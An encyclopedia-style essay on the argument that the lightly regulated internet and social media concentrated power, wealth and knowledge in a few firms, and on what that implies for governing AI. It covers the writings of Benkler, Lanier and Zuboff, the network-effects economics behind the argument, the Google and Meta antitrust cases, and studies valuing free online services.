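# The internet and social media as a warning for AI governance: the argument from unequal power, wealth and knowledge

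## What the argument says and where it came from

The argument from unequal power, wealth and knowledge is a family of arguments for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) early. Supporters claim that governments left the internet and social media largely without rules, and that a few companies came to hold an outsized share of power, wealth and knowledge. They expect advanced AI to lead to the same result, or a worse one, unless governments act while the industry is still taking shape. Opponents regard light regulation of the internet as a success and want to repeat it with AI.

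Connor Leahy gave a short version of the argument to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee on 1 December 2025. Leahy is chief executive of the AI safety research firm Conjecture and an adviser to ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies governments about the risks of advanced AI. In the official transcript, the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2025), a member named Hardy recalls that private businesses had been free to develop social media "at breakneck speed" and asks how the early days of AI compare. Leahy replied that his generation had grown up with the promise that the internet and social media would bring freedom and prosperity if left unregulated. He gave the example of the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in late 2010. He said the promises "have turned out to be lies" and that social media companies were now putting hundreds of millions of dollars into lobbying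 and similar efforts. He said AI companies were using "exactly the playbook" of building so fast that governments cannot react and holding governments back until it is too late.

That answer contains most of the argument, though Leahy talked mainly about power and speed and hardly mentioned wealth. His case for regulation didn't depend on the comparison. His opening statement was about superintelligence, meaning AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks. He considers it an extinction risk, and he asked Canada to start negotiating an international ban on developing it. Accepting or rejecting what he said about social media doesn't commit anyone to a position on that ban.

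A platform, in this debate, is a digital service that connects groups of users and sets the terms on which they meet. Google's search engine, for example, connects people who search for free with businesses that pay for ad placement. Many platforms grow through network effects, meaning that the service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Engineers train these models by using enormous computing power to feed vast amounts of data through a neural network, rather than writing them line by line, and their companies then sell access to the result. A model does not by itself connect groups of users. A company can build a platform around one, for instance by selling advertisements inside a chatbot, but it does not have to. What holds for platforms may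 therefore not hold for AI.

### From optimism to disillusion

The best-known early optimists seem to have believed what they wrote, though Leahy's word "lies" suggests that somebody knew better. John Perry Barlow, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) in anger at a new American telecommunications law that punished indecent words online with fines of up to $250,000. He told governments that they had "no sovereignty where we gather". He predicted that order would emerge online from ethics, enlightened self-interest and the common good, and that everyone would be able to enter regardless of race, economic power, military force or birth. The opponents he named were governments and the old information industries that lobbied them. He did not consider that new companies might come to make the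 rules inside cyberspace. Greenberg reported in *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016) that Barlow still stood by the text.

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, gave the optimism an economic basis in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Its first chapter, *A Moment of Opportunity and Challenge*, argues that since the mid-nineteenth century, anyone who wanted to reach a large public had needed a printing press, a transmitter or a mainframe computer, and therefore investors. Cheap computers and network connections had now given roughly a billion people the means to produce information. As evidence, Benkler pointed to what volunteers had already built, including Wikipedia, with some fifty thousand contributors, and the free operating system GNU/Linux. To the objection that a handful of websites already drew most of the attention, he answered that small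 communities of interest vet material first and pass the best of it up to the large sites, so money buys less attention than it does in television. He also wrote that there was "no guarantee" of a good outcome, and that much would depend on choices over the next decade or so.

Ten years later he was much less hopeful. *Degrees of Freedom, Dimensions of Power* (Benkler, 2016) compares two events. In 2000 the internet company AOL tried to withdraw Gnutella, a file-sharing program that two of its employees had released a day earlier, but failed because anyone was free to copy and improve the code. In 2014 Apple rejected a game that mocked the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and could keep it out of the app store that nearly all iPhone users relied on. He argues that new points of control had appeared between those dates: app stores, mobile networks, home broadband, cloud computing, and the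 large stores of personal data that let companies predict and nudge behaviour. He also lists drawbacks of the old openness, including cybercrime and spam.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who popularised the term "virtual reality", was already arguing in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013) that the digital economy was weakening the middle class. He calls the biggest data-gathering computers on a network Siren Servers. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, he gave the example of automatic translation. A company collects millions of translations that people have already made, computes statistical patterns from them and offers the result free, while the translators get nothing. Whoever owns the largest computer gains an information advantage over everyone with a smaller one, and network effects then keep users from leaving. *The Digital Economy Since Who Owns The Future?* (2015), the Shorenstein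 Center's summary of a talk by Lanier, includes all three parts of the later argument, listing wealth, power, information and data as things that had become concentrated in large companies.

Lanier's most famous and most disputed illustration compares Kodak with Instagram. As Lobo quotes it in *The internet destroyed the middle class*, Kodak at its height employed more than 140,000 people and was worth $28 billion, while the photo-sharing service Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. That is about $200,000 of company value per employee at Kodak and $77 million at Instagram. Techdirt's *Jaron Lanier's Ignorance Of History, Basic Economics And Efficiency Is Getting Ridiculous* says the idea that efficient technology destroyed the middle class makes no economic sense. The comparison is loose, since Kodak manufactured film and cameras, while Instagram ran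 on phones and servers that other companies' workers had made.

Lanier also differs from most people who now cite the internet as a warning. He saw no "evil scheme" in Silicon Valley, and his remedy was small payments to everyone whose data a company uses, which he thought would reduce the need for regulators. In *Share the Digital Wealth*, Dyson and Lanier present these payments as a way to sustain both capitalism and democracy.

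### Zuboff and surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gave the fullest account of how a company's knowledge becomes power. Her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* opens with a definition, which *The Definite Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) reproduces. Part of it describes a form of capitalism marked by "concentrations of wealth, knowledge, and power" without precedent in human history. The argument's name resembles that phrase, but she did not use that exact wording, and she was writing about a business model.

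Zuboff traces the model to Google in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*. At first the company used records of people's searches only to improve its search engine, so users got back the value they created as better results. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google began to use the records to predict which advertisements people would click. It sold advertisers the benefit of those predictions. Zuboff's term for data beyond what a service needs to improve is "behavioral surplus". Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

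Competition, she argues, then pushes companies to improve their predictions by collecting more data, and then more varied data, from homes, cars and bodies as well as screens. Eventually they try to influence what people do, because that is the surest way to predict it. Users have little leverage because advertisers are the paying customers. Zuboff therefore rejects the usual description of platforms as two-sided markets, because in her view users are only the source of the raw material, not buyers or sellers. The result is "extreme asymmetries of knowledge and power". In a passage from the book that appears in Using Data's *Unprecedented concentration of power*, she writes that concentrated knowledge produces equally concentrated power. How well companies can steer people is disputed. Benkler noted that two Facebook experiments, one on users' moods and one on voting, found statistically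 significant but small effects.

Zuboff argues that none of this was inevitable. The same technology could have served a different business model, and a democracy can restrict or even outlaw the one that won. In a *New York Times* essay, Zuboff (2020) describes a 1997 debate at the US Federal Trade Commission. Executives said that their industry could regulate itself and that government intervention would be costly, while civil libertarians warned of an unprecedented threat to individual freedom. A commissioner asked where to draw the line, and Zuboff says nobody ever drew it. Zuboff thus goes beyond criticizing what platforms had become and claims that the US missed a chance to regulate the industry.

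### The move to AI

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, applied the lesson to AI in a 2023 talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI. In the Touch the Future transcript, the first contact is with "curation AI", the software that selects what each person sees, and the second is with "creation AI", the models that generate text and images. Social media companies promised to give people a voice and connect them with friends, while their engineers tried to maximise engagement. That goal sounded harmless, but YouTube's recommendations led viewers down rabbit holes that nobody at the company had planned. Harris and Raskin said that humanity had lost the first contact and was about to repeat the mistakes with large language models.

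Their complaint is mainly about incentives, so it differs from Lanier's and Zuboff's arguments, though all of them criticise the same companies. A hundred small services competing for attention would each have the same reason to maximise engagement, so breaking up the largest platforms would do little to solve the problem and might make it worse.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, made a more systematic comparison in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media* (2024). They named five attributes of social media that have harmed society and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation. Lock-in means that switching is so hard that people keep using a product even when better ones exist. In the version that Schneier posted as *AI and the Evolution of Social Media*, they add that none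 of the five is intrinsically evil and that the solution is to limit how people use the technology. They returned to the theme in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices* (2025).

### Asymmetry, concentration and inequality

Writers on this subject often switch between "asymmetry", "concentration" and "inequality", which mean different things. An asymmetry is a gap between two parties who deal with each other, such as a company and its users. Concentration means that a few hold a large share of something, whether or not they deal with the rest. Inequality is how unevenly something is shared across a whole population.

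Evidence of market concentration, unequal wealth or unequal knowledge is not evidence of the other two, and a remedy for one can make another worse. If a country had a single search engine, owned equally by all its citizens, its search market would be completely concentrated. Knowledge would also be unequal, because the operators would know far more about each searcher than the searcher knew about them. But everyone would share the profits equally, so the business would not add to inequality of wealth. If the engine were then split into fifty companies, each given to a different family, concentration would fall, but inequality of wealth would rise as those families grew rich. Each company would still know more about its searchers than they knew about it.

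Power is harder to measure than money or market share. Benkler defines it as the capacity to change someone else's behaviour, beliefs, outcomes or circumstances, and considers it neither good nor bad in itself. It may be centralised in a legitimate government or decentralised among the members of a mob.

### The five steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument breaks down into four premises and a conclusion.

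1. Outcome: platforms concentrated power, wealth and knowledge in a few companies.
2. Cause: weak rules were a main reason.
3. Likeness: AI resembles platforms in the ways that mattered.
4. Timing: rules work better early than late.
5. Conclusion: governments should govern AI now.

The outcome step would be weaker if the companies' dominance were brief, or if most of the gains went to users. It also depends heavily on what the internet is compared with. In his 2006 chapter, Benkler compares it with commercial mass media, which already gave a few owners great influence over opinion, and rejects comparison with a utopia. By that standard, even a fairly concentrated internet could be an improvement.

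The cause step is harder to test, because nobody can rerun the 1990s with stricter laws. It would be weaker if platforms became just as dominant in countries with stronger rules, or if costs and network effects alone explained their size. Zuboff herself counts sixteen conditions that allowed surveillance capitalism to flourish. In her article on collective action, she stresses two of them, that these companies no longer depend on the public as customers and workers, and that the public has come to depend on them. The early internet also had some rules. Benkler credits common-carriage rules, which obliged telephone companies to carry everyone's traffic, with helping more than five thousand American internet providers to compete. The 1996 law that Barlow denounced contained Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. If that protection helped platforms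 grow, part of the cause was legislation rather than a lack of it.

The critics' case that AI differs from social media would be stronger if customers could switch easily between AI companies, or if open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, kept up with the best closed ones. But some differences strengthen the case for early rules. Leahy's colleague Gabriel Alfour told the House of Commons committee that nobody could control a superintelligent system once it existed. If he is right, waiting to regulate AI would be much riskier than waiting to regulate social media, which governments can still do late.

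The supporters' own examples create problems for the timing step. Zuboff holds up the laws that tamed industrial capitalism after the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth-century era of American industrial fortunes, but those laws came decades after the abuses began. Leahy praised nuclear safety regulation, which by his own account took decades of work. Early rules can also aim at the wrong thing. In 1996 Congress targeted indecent language, and the Supreme Court struck those provisions down a year later. Supporters have also placed the end of "early" at different times. Benkler saw the decisive decade as beginning in 2006 and again in 2016. The Berkman Klein Center's 2025 notice of the Sanders and Schneier essay quotes them as saying that "our collective choices in 2025" might settle how people use AI, when only a month of 2025 remained. In April 2026, according to The Singju Post (2026), Harris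 was discussing how to act before the political window closed. Several windows may have closed one after another, or people in the middle of such a change may be unable to tell how much time they have.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the rules doing more good than harm, and supporters of the argument disagree about which rules to adopt. Leahy wants a ban on superintelligence, Schneier and Sanders want limits on use, and Lanier's payments would need fewer regulators. A rule that only large companies can afford to follow could increase the concentration that worries its supporters. Those who favour light regulation, among them Canada's AI minister, who has warned against "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", can also accept that AI resembles the internet and draw the opposite conclusion. If the rise of the platforms was good for the public on balance, then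 the more AI resembles the internet, the stronger the reason to leave it alone.

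## How a few companies came to dominate search and social media

When Google entered web search in the late 1990s, people could already choose among AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos. Google overtook them with a cleaner page and better results, as Vaheesan (2026) recalls in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*. Facebook opened in 2004 as a website for Harvard students and had almost 850 million monthly users by the end of 2011, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the government's case against Meta, Facebook's parent company. Few people dispute that both companies won their early users by offering something better. To explain why they stayed on top, economists point to several features of these businesses that favour whoever is ahead, and American courts have examined the contracts and acquisitions that Google and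 Meta added to those advantages.

### Network effects and tipping

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, is the standard economic treatment of network effects. In its model, people choose a network partly by guessing how many others will join, so a network can win solely because everyone expects it to.

A made-up example shows how a lead grows, a process economists call tipping. Suppose two social networks differ only in size, and each user values a network at 10 plus 20 times its share of all users. If the shares are 60 and 40 percent, the larger network is worth 10 + 12 = 22 to each user and the smaller one 10 + 8 = 18. The leader's advantage is 4, so newcomers join it and some of the smaller network's users move over. Once the shares reach 80 and 20 percent, the values are 26 and 14, and the advantage has grown to 12.

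In the same example, a better product may fail. If the smaller network adds features worth 10 points to every user when the split is 80 to 20, a user who switches alone gets 24 and a user who stays gets 26, so nobody wants to go first. Yet if everyone moved together, each would get 40, compared with 30 if everyone were on the old network. This problem is called lock-in. W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that when each adoption makes a technology more attractive to the next adopter, early chance events can decide which technology wins, even if it isn't the better one.

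Many markets with network effects never tip, partly because users' tastes differ (Katz and Shapiro, *Systems Competition and Network Effects*, 1994). In the example, suppose that users also have personal preferences, which range evenly from 10 points in favour of the smaller network to 10 points in favour of the larger. With the market split 60 to 40, only the 30 percent of users who prefer the smaller network by more than 4 points will choose it. The leader's share therefore rises to 70 percent, then 90, then 100. If preferences instead range up to 40 points either way, 45 percent of users choose the smaller network, so the leader's share drops to 55 percent and keeps falling towards 50.

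People can also use several services at once, which economists call multihoming. If half the users of each network join the other, the 60 percent network reaches 80 percent of people and the 40 percent network reaches 70 percent. Their values become 26 and 24, so the larger network's advantage falls from 4 to 2, and it would disappear if everyone used both.

Search works differently, because people gain little from using the same engine as their neighbours. Instead, searchers attract advertisers. Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole's *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003) showed that a platform serving two groups must decide how to divide its charges between them, as well as how much to charge in total. A search engine can charge searchers nothing because advertisers pay to reach them. A new entrant therefore can't offer searchers a lower price than Google does, and has to win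 them over with quality, publicity or a place on their phones.

### Low costs and data

Serving one more user costs an online company very little. If a search engine spent $1 billion a year on collecting and indexing web pages, that would be $10 per user with 100 million users and $1 with a billion. A rival of equal quality would have to spend the same $1 billion before it had any users. Car makers also have large fixed costs, but they need steel and labour for every additional car.

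Users supply data as well as revenue. When people click the fourth result and ignore the first three, the search engine can learn to rank that page higher. In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the government's case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta of the US District Court for the District of Columbia described how this can become a loop. Google's distribution deals brought it more queries than any rival could collect. The queries improved its results, and the advertising profits helped it remain the default search engine.

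It is less clear how much the data itself contributes. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, used internal records from Microsoft's Bing, Google's main rival on desktop computers, to estimate how results for new queries improve as data accumulates. They found that more data always helps, but each addition helps less. With all of Google's click and query data, the share of Bing's results that people click would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. In an experiment, they also reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants. People noticed the drop in quality, but Bing's market share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, an estimate imprecise enough to be consistent with no fall or a fall of 9 points.

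These results suggest that lack of data is a small part of Bing's problem, but they are less informative about new companies. The estimated relationship is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement, and an entrant with a hundredth of Bing's data would gain more from Google's records than Bing would. The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. Several of them have worked at Microsoft Research, and one has been a litigation consultant for Google.

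### Defaults and switching costs

Most people never change the search engine that comes with their phone or browser, and Google paid heavily to be that engine. It gave its distribution partners more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google's contracts covered the places where Americans entered half of their search queries. Another 20 percent went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that users had downloaded themselves. Under some contracts, Google also paid phone makers and mobile carriers a higher share of revenue if they made it the default everywhere on a device, so a partner that tried another engine in one place would have lost revenue from all the others.

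Google has long argued that competition is "only a click away". The experiment by Allcott and colleagues tested this with 2,354 desktop users, 96 percent of whom did most of their searches on Google. One group had to choose a default search engine and got help making the change. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users in this group picked Bing, which seems to support Google's argument.

Other groups behaved differently after trying Bing. The researchers offered one group of Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks. Fifty-eight percent accepted, and a third of those stayed with Bing when the payment ended. Most of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected. The researchers paid another group to change their default to Bing for two days and then left them alone. Two months later, 46 percent of those who had switched were still using Bing. When asked why, 38 percent of them said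 they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy.

Being the default search engine helps Google even though few of its users want to leave, because they never find out what Bing is like. The paper estimates that switching search engines takes negligible effort, but that about a third of users pay no attention to the choice. In its model, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 percent, still leaving Google with a large majority.

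In the model, a remedy can also reduce concentration but leave users worse off. Making Bing the default on every browser would increase its share by 39 percentage points, but many users would be stuck with an engine they like less. Users would lose an average of $73 a year in consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to them beyond what they pay. Screens that ask people to choose an engine when they install Chrome, as in the European Union, would change market shares by only 1.3 points. The paper suggests making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose later, which in the model cuts Google's share by 15 points with almost no loss to users. These estimates are for desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones.

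Leaving a social network is harder than changing the default search engine in a browser. Anyone can install a new app in a minute, but it is of little use for keeping up with friends who stay on the old one, and persuading them to move takes far more effort.

### Buying rivals

A company that already dominates a market has reason to pay more for a growing rival than anyone else would. Suppose a social network earns 10 a year, and a rival would cut this to 5 while earning 3 itself. An outside investor would value the rival at 3 a year. The dominant network would value it at 5 or more, because buying it would prevent the loss.

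Facebook bought Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law along with the Justice Department, later alleged that Facebook bought both companies because it feared competing with them. WhatsApp had no social network, but the FTC argued that it might have built one. The purchases also weakened the protection users get from multihoming, which means using several competing services at once. A person who uses both Facebook and Instagram can compare the two services, but one company now sets the terms of both.

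Meta says that the purchases benefited consumers. Instagram started as a simple tool for editing and sharing photos, and Meta added many features and helped it grow. Nobody can observe what an independent Instagram would have become. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *Federal Court Doesn't "Like" FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* that the FTC reviewed both deals at the time and declined to challenge them.

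### The case against Google's search business

The Justice Department and eleven states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. American law allows a company to win a monopoly with a better product, but Mehta found that Google had protected its monopolies with exclusive distribution contracts.

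Google's share of the American search market rose from 80 percent in 2009 to 89.2 percent in 2020, and was nearly 95 percent on mobile devices. The absence of successful rivals is stronger evidence than a high share, which could simply reflect quality. No serious competitor had appeared in more than ten years. The start-up Neeva built a search engine on AI technology but could not get it onto enough devices and left the market. Microsoft believed AI had helped Bing close the quality gap on desktop computers, yet no new distributor made Bing its default.

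In September 2025 Mehta barred Google for six years from signing exclusive contracts for its search engine, its Chrome browser or its AI assistants. He also ordered it to share parts of its search index and some records of user behaviour with qualified competitors, and to sell them search results and advertisements while they build their own systems. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal restraints.

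He also let Google keep paying for default placement, although he accepted that the payments discourage change. Mehta reasoned that if he banned them, Apple and others would probably keep Google as the default anyway, since their customers prefer it, and Google would save tens of billions of dollars. Mozilla, which relies on the payments to fund its Firefox browser, feared it might go out of business. Mehta also cited an earlier version of the study by Allcott and colleagues, which predicted a large loss to consumers. He said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

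At the original trial, no witness had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing in spring 2025 put it at the centre of the case. Google objected that chatbots lay outside the markets it had monopolised. Mehta cited a precedent from the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, in which a court extended its remedy to new technologies that could do a similar job to the products Microsoft had suppressed and might weaken its hold on the market. Chatbots answer many of the questions that people used to put to a search engine, so he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app as well and allowed companies such as OpenAI to apply for Google's data. He wanted to stop Google from carrying its dominance in search over to AI.

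But the same development made him more cautious. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might compete with search, and Mehta saw this as a reason to rely partly on the market. The evidence at the hearing was mixed. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in the Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. But Google's own AI summaries had increased its American searches by 1.5 to 2 percent.

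Both sides have appealed. Government lawyers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the finding and argues that it competed on the merits, as MediaPost reported in *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the parties jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing about how to carry out the existing order. Google says enforcers are demanding more than Mehta intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

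### The advertising-technology case

Google also lost a case in Virginia over the software that places advertisements on other companies' websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had illegally monopolised markets for this software. The Justice Department asked her to break up the business, but she refused in an order that became public on 16 September 2026. Instead she imposed rules that limit Google's ability to favour itself and the advertisements running through its own servers, according to Law360's *DOJ Ad Tech Judge Won't Break Up Google's Biz*.

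Vaheesan, of the Open Markets Institute, complains that two judges found serious violations and then left Google with the means to repeat them. The institute filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases. The Justice Department called the order substantial but left open whether it would appeal the refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Counting the Meta case, American enforcers have failed in all three attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

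### The case against Meta

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 and asked the court to undo the Instagram and WhatsApp purchases. It claimed that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. It said Meta's only competitors in that market were Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025.

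Boasberg ruled thirteen years after Meta bought Instagram, and he held that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had monopoly power. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, stresses that he ruled against the FTC regardless of whether Meta had such power in 2012 and 2014. A company could therefore have been a monopolist when it bought a rival and still win this kind of case because the market had changed by the time of trial.

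Boasberg found that Meta's apps had become much more like TikTok and YouTube. Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching short videos from strangers, selected by an algorithm. People increasingly shared things with friends through private messages instead. Boasberg also relied on evidence of what people did when an app became unavailable, such as during a Meta outage in 2021 and after India banned TikTok. Kellogg Hansen (2025), another law firm, summarises this evidence as showing that users moved between Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube in significant and persistent ways. Once TikTok and YouTube counted as competitors, Meta's market share was too small for a monopoly.

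The FTC objected to this use of switching evidence, citing what lawyers call the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case about food wrapping. A monopolist raises its price, or lets quality fall, until customers are close to leaving. By then many will accept a substitute they would have ignored under competition, so their willingness to switch does not prove the company lacks power. Boasberg was not persuaded, and the FTC has appealed. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta defended the ruling by citing the small share of friends' posts in its feeds. In October the FTC was still pressing the appeals court to reinstate the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

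TikTok's growth is strong evidence that network effects can fail to protect a leader. It arrived in the United States in 2018, when most people's friends were already on Facebook, and by the start of 2025 more than 170 million Americans a month were using it. Its main feed predicts what each person will enjoy from what that person has watched, so it can entertain someone who knows nobody there, and groups of friends did not have to move together. Faster and cheaper mobile data had also made it practical to watch video anywhere. TikTok benefits from a different network effect, since viewers attract people who make videos, and those videos attract more viewers. It also improves with user data, much as a search engine does.

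### How far dominance is established

Google's dominance of general search is well established. It has lasted more than a decade, a court has examined it in detail, and the appeal is mainly about whether Google maintained it lawfully. The experiment with Bing suggests that Google would keep most of its lead even if all users were attentive and well informed, at least at the search engines' current quality. A court has also ruled that Google has a monopoly in advertising tools, which few members of the public have knowingly used.

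The evidence is weaker for social media than for search. Meta may well have had a monopoly on social networking among friends in the early 2010s, but no court has found that it did, and one has found that it does not have one today. Even so, Meta and Google own three of the four apps at the centre of the case, so a few companies still hold most of the audience that Boasberg considered. The outcome step of the argument, that platforms concentrated power in a few companies, is therefore well supported for search. For social media, it describes a small group of large competitors better than a single dominant company.

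In both search and social media, the serious challenge came from a new kind of product. Bing and Neeva had little success competing with Google's search engine, while chatbots gained a large audience within a few years. ChatGPT had more than 100 million daily users at the end of 2024, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. But Google and Meta had the money and the audience to respond with their own AI summaries and short videos, so a new technology can end a company's monopoly without driving the company out of the market.

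Network effects and low costs would have favoured large companies under almost any law, but regulators could have tried at the time to stop the exclusive contracts and the purchases of rivals.

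## Wealth: who gained from the internet economy

People who argue about whether the internet spread wealth or concentrated it often mix up three questions: how much value the new services created, who received it, and whether the internet raised inequality across whole countries. A service can give most of its value to its users and still make its owners some of the richest people in the world.

A service can give most of its value to its users and still concentrate wealth among its owners. Suppose a service is worth $100 a year to each of 3 billion users, or $300 billion in total. If the owners receive 2.2 percent of that, they get $6.6 billion, and the users keep $293.4 billion, or $97.80 each. The users as a group gain about 44 times as much as the owners. But if ten people own the company equally, each of them receives $660 million, nearly seven million times as much as a single user.

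*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates that American businesses outside farming kept 2.2 percent of the gain from innovation between 1948 and 2001 as profits above the normal return on capital. They kept so little because competitors copied new ideas and prices fell. That reasoning fits platforms less well than most businesses, since network effects and exclusive contracts can hold off competitors for years. Most of the period studied also came before Google existed, and all of it came before Facebook. The estimate is a reasonable starting point for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much platforms keep.

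### What free services are worth

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts what people pay for, so it misses most of the benefit of a free service. Officially, the information sector made up 4 to 5 percent of the American economy in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, tried to measure the missing benefit by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service. When a service is free, that amount is almost all consumer surplus.

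For Facebook, they used real money. They offered each person in a representative sample of American users one choice between keeping Facebook and leaving it for a month in return for a payment between $1 and $1,000. They carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed away. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the estimates were too imprecise to show a real decline. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more, and people who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less.

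The researchers then asked a much larger sample how much money they would want to give up whole categories of service for a year, but this time the payments were hypothetical. The median American wanted $17,530 to give up all search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for digital maps and $322 for social media.

The first three figures add up to almost $30,000 a year, more than many people earn. Many respondents may have been thinking of their jobs, and people can demand more to give something up than they could ever pay for it, so nobody could collect that money as revenue. The $17,530 was the amount for losing every search engine at once. If Google alone disappeared, most people would use Bing and lose far less, so only a small part of that figure measures what Google adds.

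The answers also depend on who is asked and how. In a laboratory experiment with European students, the median participant wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for one month. In the American survey, the median for giving up all instant messaging for a year was $155. WhatsApp matters more to European students than messaging apps do to most Americans, but a gap that large suggests that such surveys are better at ranking services than at measuring their value in money.

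Other methods give smaller totals. According to research summarised in *How much is social media worth?*, eBay users gained a median of $4 per transaction in 2003, or $7 billion altogether. In a 2025 presentation, Brynjolfsson estimated that including the free value of Facebook in GDP would raise American growth between 2003 and 2017 from 1.83 to 1.87 percent a year, a small increase for the economy but a large one to come from a single website.

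Facebook also seems to keep more than 2.2 percent of the value it creates. In 2017 it took in about $84 per user in the United States and Canada, and about half of its revenue was operating profit. The median user's $38 a month comes to roughly $450 a year, compared with about $42 in profit per user for Facebook, which is between 8 and 9 percent of the two combined. This estimate is rough because it compares an average with a median and leaves out what advertisers gained. Boing Boing's *Facebook is worth much less to its users than search and email* (2018) also reports that Facebook keeps a larger share of its value than search and email services do.

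Free online services may benefit poorer people most. In *The Digital Welfare of Nations*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues ran similar experiments on ten digital goods in 13 countries. They estimated the total benefit at more than $2.5 trillion a year, about 6 percent of the countries' combined GDP, and found that poorer people and poorer countries gained more relative to their incomes. If a rich person and a poor person both get $500 of value from an online map, the poor person's living standard rises by a larger percentage. Four of the researchers worked at Meta. NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services* explains that all 39,717 participants were Facebook users recruited through Facebook's survey system. The researchers used Meta's data on its users to adjust for this, but people who had avoided or left Facebook could not take part.

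### Users who would prefer that the service did not exist

All these estimates assume that a service doesn't affect people who don't use it, which may be wrong for social media. A student who leaves TikTok while all her friends stay can feel left out, so she may demand a large payment to quit even if she would be happier in a world without TikTok.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers asked the students to suppose that all participants at their university were also being paid to leave, the averages fell to $40 and $36, as one would expect from network effects.

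Finally, the researchers asked students about deactivating everyone's account at once, including their own. Users were now willing to pay an average of $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. By this measure, 64 percent of active TikTok users and 48 percent of active Instagram users would be better off without the product. Students without an account would have paid more, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

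The researchers had promised to carry out the mass deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45 percent, so some may have treated the question as hypothetical. But those who thought it more likely gave more negative answers, which suggests that disbelief did not cause the result. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps to check whether students were reacting to technology companies in general or to the way the question was put. Students still placed a large positive value on maps.

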